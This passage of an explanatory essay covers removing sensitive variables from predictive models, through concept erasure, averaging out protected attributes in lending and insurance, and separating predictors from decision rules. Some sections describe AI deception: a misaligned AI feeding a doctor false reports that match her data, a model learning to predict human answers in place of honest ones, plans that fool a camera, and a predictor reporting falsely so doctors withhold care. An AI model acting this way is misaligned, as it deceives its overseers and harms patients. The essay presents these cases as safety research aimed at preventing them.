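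In the X-ray data, about 88 per cent of the images with a chest tube showed pneumothorax, against 11 per cent of those without. Suppose pneumothorax raises a patient's score by d points on average, with or without a tube. Patients with a tube will then average 0.77d higher because more of them have the condition. Erasure makes the two averages equal, so among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must score 0.77d lower. The tube now counts as evidence against pneumothorax. In the experiment, treated cases did become harder to detect than untreated ones, and the AUROC of a linear pneumothorax classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

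Attackers using nonlinear classifiers lost much less. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. He et al. found the same weakness on photographs of faces, hiding one labelled attribute at a time across 85 task-attribute pairs. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, a linear classifier scored about 0.54 to 0.55, and a small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

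SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, also preserves the representation's covariance with the task, but on the X-rays this made almost no difference once linear classifiers had been retrained. He and colleagues had more success by erasing only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis, which means accepting whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. This restored the pneumothorax classifier to 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable as LEACE did.

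Exact erasure therefore improves on the adversarial method if a linear model will make the decision, but it guarantees little if a neural network will make it. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can block every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain Z in encrypted form. The paper also leaves open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode Z nonlinearly.

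### Hiding information from an AI that may be misaligned

So far, the designer has hidden Z because it should not influence the decision. A designer may also hide information because she doesn't trust the AI. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyse a designer who chooses which patient attributes to reveal to an AI that either shares her goal or has the opposite one.

The designer knows from past data the share p of patients who need a treatment. She gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly, loses 1 for each she treats needlessly, and gets 0 for each she leaves untreated. She reveals an additional attribute to the AI without knowing how it relates to need. The AI knows, and reports how need varies with the attribute. She then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. A misaligned AI can lie, but she would catch any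 report inconsistent with p.

Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the attribute separates exactly these patients from the rest. An honest report earns the designer 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI can instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the lie matches her data. She treats the 60 per cent who don't need it and loses 0.6 per patient.

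The doctor can limit the damage by revealing less to the AI. Suppose 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the revealed attribute singles out 1 per cent of all patients. The AI can then cause needless treatment of at most that 1 per cent. It cannot get her to treat the other 99 per cent, because she would do so only if at least half of them needed it, which is impossible when only 25 per cent of all patients do. More generally, when the share p of patients who need treatment is below one third, revealing an attribute that isolates a share q of patients, up to p, gives a best case of q and a worst case of −q. If she weights the two cases by the probability that the AI is aligned or misaligned, she should reveal nothing when misalignment is more likely than not, and otherwise reveal enough to allow perfect targeting.

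When p is between one third and two thirds, the AI has more room to lie, and a compromise can be worthwhile. With p at 0.4, revealing an attribute that isolates just under a fifth of patients gives a best case of about 0.2 and a worst case of about −0.2. Full disclosure has the highest expected payoff if the probability of misalignment is below one third, the compromise does between one third and one half, and silence does above that. Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer limit how informative the attributes can be. If at most a third of patients need treatment and she is moderately worried about misalignment, she should reveal attributes that pick out rare groups with a definite need and pool everyone else.

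The model deliberately assumes that a misaligned AI does as much harm as it can and that the unknown facts turn out as badly as possible. The designer limits the damage by treating patients differently only according to the attributes she chose to reveal. The model's most useful feature is that this protection works even though both types of AI know the true relationship between attributes and need.

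### Keeping a capable system ignorant

Other proposals do depend on withholding information from the model. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses one in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. A developer trains a model to answer questions honestly, but predicting what a human would say may be easier to learn. Both strategies can score well in training. If the model had too little information about people to predict their answers, honesty might be easier to learn. Here, Z is a set of facts about humans and the training process.

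Christiano doubts that this would work. Any realistic environment contains things people have made, which reveal something about how people think. Training on questions and answers could itself supply enough information to infer how humans see the world. He is also uneasy about a safety method that relies on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He would rather find methods that still work when the AI understands people and its own training well.

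In the comments, one reader suggests designing a system that forgets a fact however often it is told. A reply compares this to adversarial training, in which an adversary tries to extract the fact from the model, but points out that the adversary's success is informative only if it doesn't already know the fact. This works for ethnicity, because it differs between applicants and the adversary has to work it out for each one. Facts about what humans are like don't vary in this way, and nobody can rerun the training in worlds where humans are different. An adversary trained to answer questions about humans might therefore learn the answers itself. If the developer prevents this by limiting the adversary's training time or computing power, the adversary may be too weak to extract what the model knows.

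### When to hide

The formula for omitted-variable bias gives the proxy effect as cδ, which helps show when deleting Z is enough. Deletion also reduces accuracy. In the linear model, it raises the mean squared error of the risk estimates by c² times the variance of Z that remains once X is known. In the lending example, this increase is 0.10² × 0.16 = 0.0016. If both groups were spread evenly across the postcodes, the proxy effect would vanish, but the increase in error would be 0.10² × 0.25 = 0.0025. Inputs that reveal Z make hiding it less effective, but they also reduce the loss of accuracy, because the model can use them to recover some of the information in Z.

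Hiding Z is therefore the right choice when Z adds little to prediction and the allowed inputs carry little information about Z. The first condition keeps the loss of accuracy small, and the second keeps the model from inferring Z from the other inputs. If group added only 0.01 to the risk of default, deleting it would barely reduce accuracy, and the proxy effect would be 0.006 even with the current segregation of postcodes. A short application form with a few well-understood fields is more likely to meet the second condition than an essay or an X-ray.

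Even then, hiding the variable addresses only response and proxy effects. A recommender can still change opinions it doesn't receive as input, and a developer can still select models using readings that the models never receive. A lender whose data fail both conditions may do better to train with Z and then average Z's contribution out of the predictions.

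## Training with the variable and averaging it out

When a lender deletes the group column, postcode takes on part of the group's weight. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that prevents this and keeps more accuracy than banning postcodes and other contentious inputs outright. The developer first trains the model on every input, including Z, so that postcode keeps its own weight. When she scores an applicant, she ignores that person's value of Z. Instead she runs the applicant through the model once for each possible value and averages the results, weighting each value by its share of the population:

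h(x) = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] · P(z)

Here Y is the outcome, x stands for the applicant's allowed inputs, and E[Y | x, z] is the model's prediction for someone with those inputs and the value z. In a linear model, a shortcut is to enter the population average of Z for everybody.

Deleting Z amounts to a similar sum. As Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, point out, the best prediction without Z is

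E[Y | x] = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] · P(z | x).

Only the last term differs. P(z | x) depends on the applicant's postcode, so the sum contains an inference about which group she probably belongs to. Using P(z), which is the same for everyone, removes that inference.

The averaged formula also has a causal reading. Suppose Z influences both postcode and default, and nothing else influences both. Then h(x) is the risk that a randomly chosen person would have if someone moved her to postcode x.

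### Averaging in the lending example

Half of the invented lender's applicants belong to group 1. The averaged prediction is therefore 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25 for postcode type 1, and 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15 for type 0. The gap of 0.10 is what postcode adds by itself, so averaging has removed the proxy effect of 0.06.

| Applicants | True average risk | Average prediction, Z deleted | Average prediction, Z averaged out |
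|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode type 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Postcode type 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Group 0 | 0.12 | 0.152 | 0.17 |
| Group 1 | 0.28 | 0.248 | 0.23 |

Averaging out the group variable makes the predictions less accurate. The model predicts an average risk of 0.23 for group 1, whose true risk is 0.28, and 0.17 for group 0, whose true risk is 0.12. The mean squared error of the risk estimates is 0.0025, compared with 0.0016 after deletion. In a linear model, the error from averaging equals c² times the variance of Z, where c is Z's weight. The predictions are also wrong on average for each postcode type. A lender that used them to set interest rates would overcharge type 0 and undercharge type 1, and a competitor that had only deleted the group column could lure away the type 0 customers. The lender also couldn't keep its old rule of approving anyone with a risk below 0.15,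 because nobody would qualify.

If the lender approved the safer half of its applicants based on postcode alone, averaging would change nothing, since type 0 comes out safer either way. With a second input, averaging can change who gets a loan. Suppose an irregular income adds 0.13 to the risk and is unrelated to group and postcode. One applicant lives in postcode type 1 with a regular income, and another lives in type 0 with an irregular one. Deleting the group column makes postcode count for more than income, so their predicted risks are 0.28 and 0.25, and the second looks safer. Averaging gives 0.25 and 0.28, so the first looks safer.

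Z can still influence predictions after averaging. In the university example, race affects which high school a student attends. The school would keep its own weight after averaging, so a student's predicted grade could still differ if her race were different. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the insurance version of the method as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of a protected attribute. This claim is too strong whenever the attribute affects one of the allowed inputs.

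### When the groups have different weights

So far, postcode has had the same effect on both groups. Suppose instead that living in postcode type 1 is riskier for group 1:

risk = 0.10 + 0.10X + 0.10Z + 0.10XZ.

Postcode type 1 now adds 0.10 to the risk of someone in group 0 and 0.20 to the risk of someone in group 1. The averaged predictions are 0.15 and 0.30, which gives postcode a weight of 0.15. In general the weight is 0.10 + 0.10 · P(Z=1), so it would be 0.12 if group 1 made up a fifth of the population and 0.19 if it made up nine tenths. The score doesn't use an applicant's own group, but Z still affects the rule through the make-up of the population. For a group 0 resident of postcode type 1, postcode adds 0.05 more to her score than to her risk, because its effect is larger in group 1.

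The developer therefore has to decide whose shares to use. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, replace P(z) with a "pricing distribution" that the insurer chooses, and treat the actual shares as the natural default. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, distinguish two populations an insurer might consider. Whether premiums cover claims depends on the insurer's current customers, but a regulator may care about everyone the insurer will offer the prices to. If group 1 made up half of the customers but a fifth of that wider population, switching from the customers' shares to the wider population's would lower the weight on postcode from 0.15 to 0.12.

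Averaging can also get the total wrong. In the example with the extra term, 24 per cent of applicants default, but the averaged predictions imply 22.5 per cent. They fall short because averaging ignores the concentration of group 1 in the postcode type that is worst for it. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, identify this bias and propose corrections. They would calculate the total from all the available characteristics, on the grounds that discrimination can occur only when the insurer divides the total among individuals. The lender can correct its total by averaging as if group 1 made up 60 per cent of the population. The predictions become 0.16 and 0.32, which average 0.24, and the weight on postcode rises to 0.16.

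### Pretrial release in New York

Researchers tested averaging on court records from New York City. The sample contained 264,379 cases in which judges released a Black or white man before trial after an arrest between November 2008 and November 2013. The models predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, which happened in 15 per cent of cases. The inputs resembled those of a common risk-assessment tool and included age, the current charge, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear. Every input correlated with race, so a rule that allowed only uncorrelated inputs would have excluded them all.

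The researchers compared four models. One used race like any other input, one left it out, and one averaged it out. The fourth learned its weights from white defendants alone and applied them to everyone. In the averaging formula, this gives one value of Z all the weight. The researchers considered this model because a Black defendant's criminal record may partly reflect how the police treat Black people, in which case the records of white defendants are a better guide to what a conviction predicts. The table shows what would happen if judges released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

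| Model | Black share of those released | Failures to appear among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Weights from white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Most of the change comes from deleting race. Averaging adds just under one percentage point to the Black share, because the proxy effects in these data are small. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than otherwise similar white defendants, and leaving race out barely moved the other weights. For example, being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points with race in the model and by 2.8 without it. Scaling up to the whole city, the researchers estimated that averaging would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over the period than deletion, with 76 more failures to appear.

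The weights learned from white defendants were very different from those in the full model. A property charge lowered the predicted risk by 1.3 points in the full model but raised it by 2.6 points in the white-only one. Training only on white defendants also had a less consistent effect on release. When the simulation released 70 per cent of defendants instead of half, the white-only model released a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than the model that left race out.

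All of these figures come from people whom judges had chosen to release, so they don't show how the detained defendants would have behaved. Averaging also cannot correct a biased record. If the police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, the model will still count their prior convictions against them as heavily as anyone else's.

### Insurance prices

Actuaries have developed the method furthest. Lindholm and colleagues describe their formula as essentially the same as Pope and Sydnor's, and add a probabilistic justification. They illustrate it with an invented health insurer that may not use gender. Its 157 smokers make 36 claims and its 432 non-smokers make 76, so an insurer that ignored gender would base its prices on 22.9 claims per 100 smokers and 17.6 per 100 non-smokers. But 85 per cent of the smokers are women, compared with 30 per cent of the non-smokers, and women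 in this example claim more often whether or not they smoke.

In the counts, women who smoke make 24.1 claims per 100 and men who smoke make 16.7. Women are 44.8 per cent of all customers, so the averaged rate for smokers is 0.448 × 24.1 + 0.552 × 16.7, or about 20.0. The same calculation gives 18.4 for non-smokers, so the surcharge for smoking falls from 5.3 claims per 100 to 1.6. About 70 per cent of the original surcharge therefore arose because smokers are more likely to be women. The averaged rates imply 110.8 claims in total, but the insurer faces 112, so it would have to raise its prices by about 1 per cent to cover the difference.

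City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) reports a study that found something similar in real data from a motor insurance portfolio. Under standard pricing models, young members of one minority ethnic group would pay more than they would if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

Averaging makes some customers subsidise others. In the original lending example, residents of postcode type 0 pay for a risk of 0.15 but have an average risk of 0.12, and the difference covers residents of type 1. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, try to avoid such subsidies. They too model losses using every characteristic, then look for the probability distribution closest to the original under which small proportional changes in the protected characteristic no longer affect the price. They also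 require expected losses, given the permitted characteristics, to stay the same. Applied to each postcode type in the lending example, that condition would keep the expected loss for type 1 at 0.28, which includes the proxy effect. Avoiding subsidies between postcode types unavoidably conflicts with removing the proxy effect, because a price that depends only on postcode type and covers the average loss in each type is by definition the price without Z. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would therefore charge the same price as if it had deleted Z. The method can change only the part of a price that exceeds the expected loss, such as a margin for risk.

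Another objection to averaging is that the prices still differ between groups, as 0.23 and 0.17 do in the lending example. Lindholm and colleagues argue that a fair price need not remove such differences. In their example, a protected characteristic carries no information about claims once the insurer knows the permitted ones, so there is no proxy effect to remove. A price equal to expected claims still fails all three of the most popular statistical tests of group fairness. To pass the test of demographic parity, the insurer would have to charge everyone the same, because its permitted characteristics correlate with the protected one. A competitor could still price on the characteristic that determines expected claims if that characteristic did not correlate with the protected one among its own customers. This is a good reason not to judge averaging by demographic parity, although it will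 not persuade people who think that groups should pay the same on average.

### Flexible models and missing data

The formula does not require a linear model. A developer can run an applicant through a neural network once for each value of Z and average the outputs. But the averaging works only if the network has learned the effects of Z and the other inputs separately, which flexible methods do not always do. One critic demonstrated this problem using the lasso, a form of regression that drops inputs that add little to accuracy. The lasso kept race when trained on some samples and dropped it when trained on others. When it drops race, the weights on the other inputs can again absorb its effect.

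One proposed repair, stripping race from every other input before training, can reintroduce the influence it was meant to remove. In the lending example, 20 per cent of group 0 and 80 per cent of group 1 live in postcode type 1. Subtracting these group averages turns a type 1 address into 0.8 for someone in group 0 and 0.2 for someone in group 1. With a weight of 0.10 on the stripped input and an overall average risk of 0.20, their predictions are 0.28 and 0.22, so two neighbours now have different scores because they belong to different groups. A simpler solution is to exempt Z from the penalty that makes the lasso drop inputs.

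Averaging also relies on predictions for kinds of people who may be very rare. If nearly everyone in a postcode belongs to group 1, the prediction for its few group 0 residents will be unreliable, but the average gives it the same weight as in any other postcode. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their definition takes the statistical model as given and does not cover errors caused by data that underrepresent some group.

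Developers often don't know Z for everyone. *A Multi-Task Network Approach* addresses this by proposing a network that takes only the permitted characteristics as input and produces a separate price for each protected group. The insurer then averages these prices. The network also learns to predict the protected characteristic of customers who haven't disclosed it. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network with complete information. When much of the protected information was missing, it did far better than a network trained only on the customers who had supplied it. The drawback is that the insurer then has a model that predicts its customers' ethnicity.

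### Answer length in language-model evaluations

Developers often compare language models by asking a judge, human or automated, which of two answers is better. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so a model can climb the rankings by being wordy. In 2024, AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an automated judge, gained a length-controlled version. This version fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then predicts the choice with the difference in length set to zero. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, adopted a similar correction for length and formatting, such as headings and lists.

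Suppose a model would win 52 per cent of comparisons against answers of the same length. A longer answer adds ten percentage points to its chance of winning, and a shorter one subtracts ten. If its answers are longer in 80 per cent of comparisons and shorter in the rest, it wins 0.52 + 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 58 per cent. The correction brings this back to 52 per cent. The evaluator gives all the weight to one value of Z, equal length, as with the white-only weights in New York.

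The correction reduces the benefit of training a model to pad its answers, but only with respect to the features in the regression. Holding length fixed can also discard part of a real advantage, since a longer answer may win because it explains more. The lending example does not have this problem, because moving to another postcode does not change anyone's ethnic group.

### Whether the law allows it

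Averaging requires data on Z, which the law may forbid a developer to use or even to collect. Regulation B bans American lenders from considering race and generally stops them from asking applicants about it. Supporters of averaging argue that it uses race in training to keep race out of the result, since two applicants who differ only in race get the same score. They add that American courts have not always applied their strictest test when governments use racial information, for example in the census or in descriptions of suspects. Opponents reply that the developer still deliberately takes race into account.

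*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) cites scholars who disagree about how the law treats corrections to a model. Pauline Kim holds that some corrections are not discrimination and need no special scrutiny. Jason Bent thinks that race-aware corrections need the same justification as affirmative action, and Sandra Mayson warns that using race in a model may count as intentional discrimination. Bent's and Mayson's views became more worrying for developers in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions. The Court also repeated the principle that what "cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". That principle could support averaging, because a proxy effect is an indirect use of race, but an opponent could equally call the correction an indirect way to help one group.

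According to Fagan, American law has no clear test for proxies. He proposes removing a proxy whenever this would not reduce accuracy, and perhaps capping the power of those that remain. He imagines a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Once the bank adds marital status to the model, both inputs lose all their predictive power. Averaging out marital status would therefore leave the bank with the same prediction for everyone. Fagan's rule would let it keep the two proxies unless it could find an equally accurate input less closely tied to marriage.

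European insurers face a similar difficulty, since EU law prohibits them from using gender to set prices. Lindholm and colleagues conclude that an insurer generally has to collect the protected characteristic to set prices free of proxy effects, though they do not claim that their definitions match those of any particular legal system.

The removal of the effects test from Regulation B in 2026 makes averaging less attractive to American lenders. An unintended proxy effect now carries less legal risk, but the ban on considering race remains. Unless the lawsuit against this change succeeds, a cautious lender has more reason to delete the group column than to average it out. Age is an exception because Regulation B lets scoring systems use it.

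## Separating the predictor from the decision rule

Averaging removes Z from the predictions before anyone acts on them. Another design keeps Z in the predictions and divides the system in two. A predictor uses every available input, including Z, to estimate what will happen. A separate decision rule, with its own written objective, uses the estimates to make choices. Anyone can then find out what the system aims at by reading the decision rule.

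Separating the predictor from the decision rule prevents very little by itself. The invented lender's cut-off of 0.15 is the same for every group, but its decisions still depend on Z when the predicted risks do. However, the design prevents the proxy effect, because postcode keeps its own weight of 0.10 when the model also includes the group. The designer has to write any other prohibition into the decision rule.

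### Fairness as a matter for the decision rule

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should change only how people use the predictions, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group, and not the predictor itself.

In the lending example, deleting the group column would do no harm to a lender with separate cut-offs. Group adds the same 0.10 to everyone's risk, so deleting it leaves the ranking within each group unchanged. Z matters more when an input means different things in different groups. Suppose managers' ratings help to predict how much a salesperson will sell, but the managers give every woman the lowest rating. A model without a column for sex has to treat ratings the same way for everybody, and it will underestimate women's sales. If the column is included, the model can learn to ignore women's ratings.

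Kleinberg and colleagues tested the argument on data from a national survey that followed American pupils from 1988 to 2000. The sample contained 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The models used school records and test scores to predict whether a student's college grades would average below 2.75. The researchers then simulated a college that admits half the students, ranks Black and white applicants separately, and decides how far down each list to go. The table shows how diverse the class could be if the college accepted that 14 per cent of its students would average below 2.75.

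| Predictor | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Race left out | 7% |
| Inputs adjusted to have the same average in both groups | 11% |
| Race included | 19% |

The model without race did worse because it misranked Black students relative to one another. It put some of them in the second-riskiest tenth, while the model with race put those same students in the safest tenth.

There are two reasons for some caution about the size of the gain. Black students made up about a tenth of the sample. If the simulated applicants had the same make-up, a class that was 19 per cent Black would include nearly every Black applicant, which is an extreme policy. The model also had data on only 469 Black students from which to estimate how the weights differ between groups.

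Another admissions study, *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024), retrained ranking models on resampled versions of the same data to see how much an applicant's rank depended on chance. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. But the rankings were unstable under every policy, and at most 9 per cent of applicants were consistently in the top 20 per cent. Even if its stated objective were good, a decision rule with a sharp cut-off would therefore settle many cases by chance.

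### Who controls the decision rule

In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues formalize the argument with a "social planner" who chooses whom to admit or hire and cares about both performance and equality between groups. They prove that her concern for equality does not affect how she builds the predictor. She gives it every informative input and adjusts the decision rule to promote equality.

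This holds even when the data are biased. Suppose an employer predicts performance reviews, and reviewers mark every member of one group a point too low. The employer can lower that group's cut-off by a point. But she has to know the size of the bias, which she may not be able to learn from the data. If reviewers are harsher on some members of the group than on others, the ranking within the group is also wrong, and lowering the cut-off won't fix that.

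The argument changes when a regulator oversees private firms, some of which want to discriminate. Each additional input can improve a firm's predictions, but it also gives a discriminating firm another way to screen people out. The regulator therefore has reason to restrict inputs when firms disclose nothing. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can let them use anything that predicts performance and still eliminate discrimination.

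However, the result for private firms assumes that the groups perform equally well once the firm knows everyone's other characteristics. Group membership then adds nothing to an accurate prediction, so the model leaves out the hardest case, in which Z is informative and the firm would profit from using it. The invented lender is in that position. The case for giving Z to the predictor is strongest when whoever controls the decision rule also wants the prohibition to hold.

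### Equal outcomes without using Z in the decision

Developers sometimes want more equal outcomes but don't want the decision to depend openly on Z. One family of methods uses Z in training to bring groups' acceptance rates closer together, but produces a model that does not take Z as an input. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) argues that such methods often reintroduce the dependence on Z in a worse form.

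They simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, and candidates with more than about ten years of it were more likely than not to be hired. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, so employers had hired far more men. The data also recorded hair length, which had no bearing on the job but differed between men and women. A model trained to equalise hiring rates without using gender as an input gave weight to hair length. It came close to equal rates, but it rejected some short-haired women whom a model based on experience would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men.

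Lipton and colleagues also prove that the most accurate way to reach a given balance between groups is to rank people by a prediction that uses Z and set a separate cut-off for each group. A rule without access to Z does no better, and usually does worse. In the lending example, a lender that wants to approve half of each group can use separate cut-offs to approve group 0 applicants from postcode type 0, all of group 1 in postcode type 0, and enough of group 1 in type 1 to reach half. On average, 18 per cent of these borrowers default. A lender that knows only postcodes can equalise the groups' approval rates only by approving the same share of both postcode types. This does no better than choosing borrowers at random, and 20 per cent of them default.

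The second lender could do better by collecting inputs that reveal an applicant's group, even if those inputs don't help predict default. Lipton and colleagues warn that these methods give developers an incentive to add such inputs. If the inputs reveal Z completely, the model can treat the groups differently in any way, even though Z is not formally one of its inputs.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out a further harm in university admissions. Such a method can equalise admission rates by favouring applicants to subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A policy meant to help women then disadvantages those who apply to study machine learning.

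Averaging Z out also uses Z only in training, but it avoids this problem because it does not try to equalise hiring rates, so hair length would correctly keep zero weight. Separate cut-offs also avoid the problem, but they make Z part of the decision rule. American law is unlikely to allow this for race, given Regulation B and the Supreme Court's ruling on admissions. Separate cut-offs suit a designer who wants to correct an inequality openly, but one who must keep decisions from responding to Z needs some other barrier between the predictor and the rule.

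### One predictor for many objectives

A lender may change its decision rule often, for instance when defaults become more expensive, and would prefer not to retrain the predictor each time. Computer scientists have shown when a developer can train a predictor once and use it for a whole family of later objectives. Such a predictor is called an *omnipredictor*.

Let p(x) be the predicted probability that an outcome y equals 1, and let ℓ(t, y) be the loss from taking action t when the outcome is y. The action could be the size of a loan. For any objective in the family, the user chooses the t that minimises

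p(x) · ℓ(t, 1) + (1 − p(x)) · ℓ(t, 0).

The guarantee is relative to an agreed class of rival rules, such as all linear rules. The user's average loss is at most slightly higher than that of the best rule in the class for this objective.

Multicalibration is enough to ensure this when the losses are convex, meaning that the loss from an average of several actions is never more than the average of their losses. It requires that, among people who receive the same prediction v, a share v have y = 1 and no rival rule's action correlates with the outcome. Each rival therefore takes the same average action for people with y = 1 as for people with y = 0. Because the loss is convex, replacing the rival's varied actions with that average cannot increase its loss. The rival then takes a single action for everyone in the set, so it cannot do better than the formula, which already picks the best single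 action for them.

The guarantee also requires that the loss depend only on the action and the outcome, and not change too abruptly with the action. Future cases must resemble the training data, and the action must not change the outcome. This basic version doesn't cover a requirement of equal approval rates, because the loss from one decision would then depend on how the lender treats everyone else. An omnipredictor makes separation practical, but it is not a firewall, because decisions based on p(x) can still respond to Z if p(x) uses Z.

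### AI systems built only to predict

Some AI researchers hope to apply the same separation to very capable systems. The AI would supply knowledge about the world, and people would supply the goals.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a large language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would record, where the camera is the process that collects the model's training text from the internet. Users steer the model by conditioning it on an observation. For example, they might give it a record of a researcher starting a project, then ask for a record of the project a year later. The proposal is meant to separate the ability to predict from the purpose the prediction serves.

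This separation depends on the model being myopic, meaning it makes each output the best available prediction and never picks one to make later predictions easier. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that training on a prediction task does not by itself establish how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Even with a perfect predictor of this kind, someone who chooses plans by their predicted camera images could end up with a plan that fools the camera. If a thief puts a screen in front of a camera watching a diamond, the correct prediction may be a picture of the diamond. A predictor with no goals may also produce output that serves an agent's goals when it predicts that agent's words.

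LawZero, an AI safety organisation, is working on a more elaborate version. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) claim that understanding can be separated from any preference about how the world turns out. Their design has an estimator, which only assigns probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments. The generator is allowed to produce misleading arguments because the estimator evaluates them. The developers also rewrite the training data to attribute claims to their sources. A flat-Earth claim on a web page then becomes evidence about the person who wrote it, and the estimator has to assess separately whether the claim is true.

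To keep the estimator neutral, they propose "consequence invariance", which requires that neither the estimator nor any update to it depend on how good or bad the effects of its predictions are, by any standard. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning, because the rewards can depend on those effects. The requirement would also have to cover the developers' own choices, because keeping whichever estimator had the best effects in use could bring back the selection pressure that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to influence what they predicted.

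One intended use of the predictor is as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's action would cause harm. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the guardrail would also need a separate decision rule.

### When predictions change the outcome

The main weakness of these designs is that a prediction can affect what it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it.

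Suppose the hospital scores its predictor by squared error, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. If the prediction is p and the true risk is q, the expected error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how wrong the prediction is, and the second measures how uncertain the patient's fate is.

| Prediction | Extra care | True risk | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No | 0.90 | 0.58 |
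| 0.70 | No | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 0.71 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The predictor gets its best score by reporting exactly 0.70, which leaves these patients without the care that would save most of them. The doctors' rule is designed only to save lives, but the predictor's objective affects the decision through the number it reports. Here Z is whether the patient survives, which the predictor needs to forecast but should not steer. The predictor has a control incentive on Z because its report affects the patient's care and therefore the predictor's score.

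Ordinary training might never find the 0.70 strategy. Hudson notes that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps, would keep moving the prediction back and forth across the threshold. The danger is greater if the model searches for high-scoring predictions, or if developers or markets select the predictors that score best. A model trained only on past data could also start to influence outcomes once people use its predictions.

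Fornasiere and colleagues recognise the problem and would train the estimator only on hypothetical questions, such as how likely a death would be if it answered 0.90. If several answers would be correct once given, a rule that ignores consequences could choose among them. In the intensive care example, no answer would be correct once given, since answering 0.90 lowers the risk to 0.20 and answering 0.20 leaves it at 0.90. But the doctors could learn what they need to know from the answers to the hypothetical questions. Ensuring that these answers are accurate remains an open problem.

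The same difficulty arises if the doctors ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without. An honest predictor reports 0.20 and 0.90, the doctors give extra care, and the predictor's expected error is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. A dishonest one reports 0.95 with extra care and 0.90 without. The doctors then withhold the care, and the expected error falls to 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The doctors don't discover that the 0.95 was false because they never see what would have happened with extra care.

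Hudson cites an earlier proof that this problem is general. If a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single predictor will lead her to the best action. Rewarding the predictor for each survivor would fix the hospital's problem, but in general this approach would require the designer to put a value on every outcome.

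### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much it beats the others. With two predictors, A's score is B's error minus A's, so the scores always add up to zero. Both predict outcomes for the same patients, so the term q(1 − q) appears in both errors and cancels, and neither predictor can raise its score by making a patient's outcome easier to predict.

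Suppose both predictors give the same false report about extra care, so each scores zero. For each treatment, the doctors use the more favourable of the two predictions, then choose the treatment that looks best. If A changes its report from 0.95 to the true 0.20, the doctors give extra care. A then gains the difference between B's expected error and its own, which is (0.95 − 0.20)², or about 0.56. The shared false report is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium neither predictor can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that decision makers choose the best action in every equilibrium of this scheme. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can provide the incentive for honesty.

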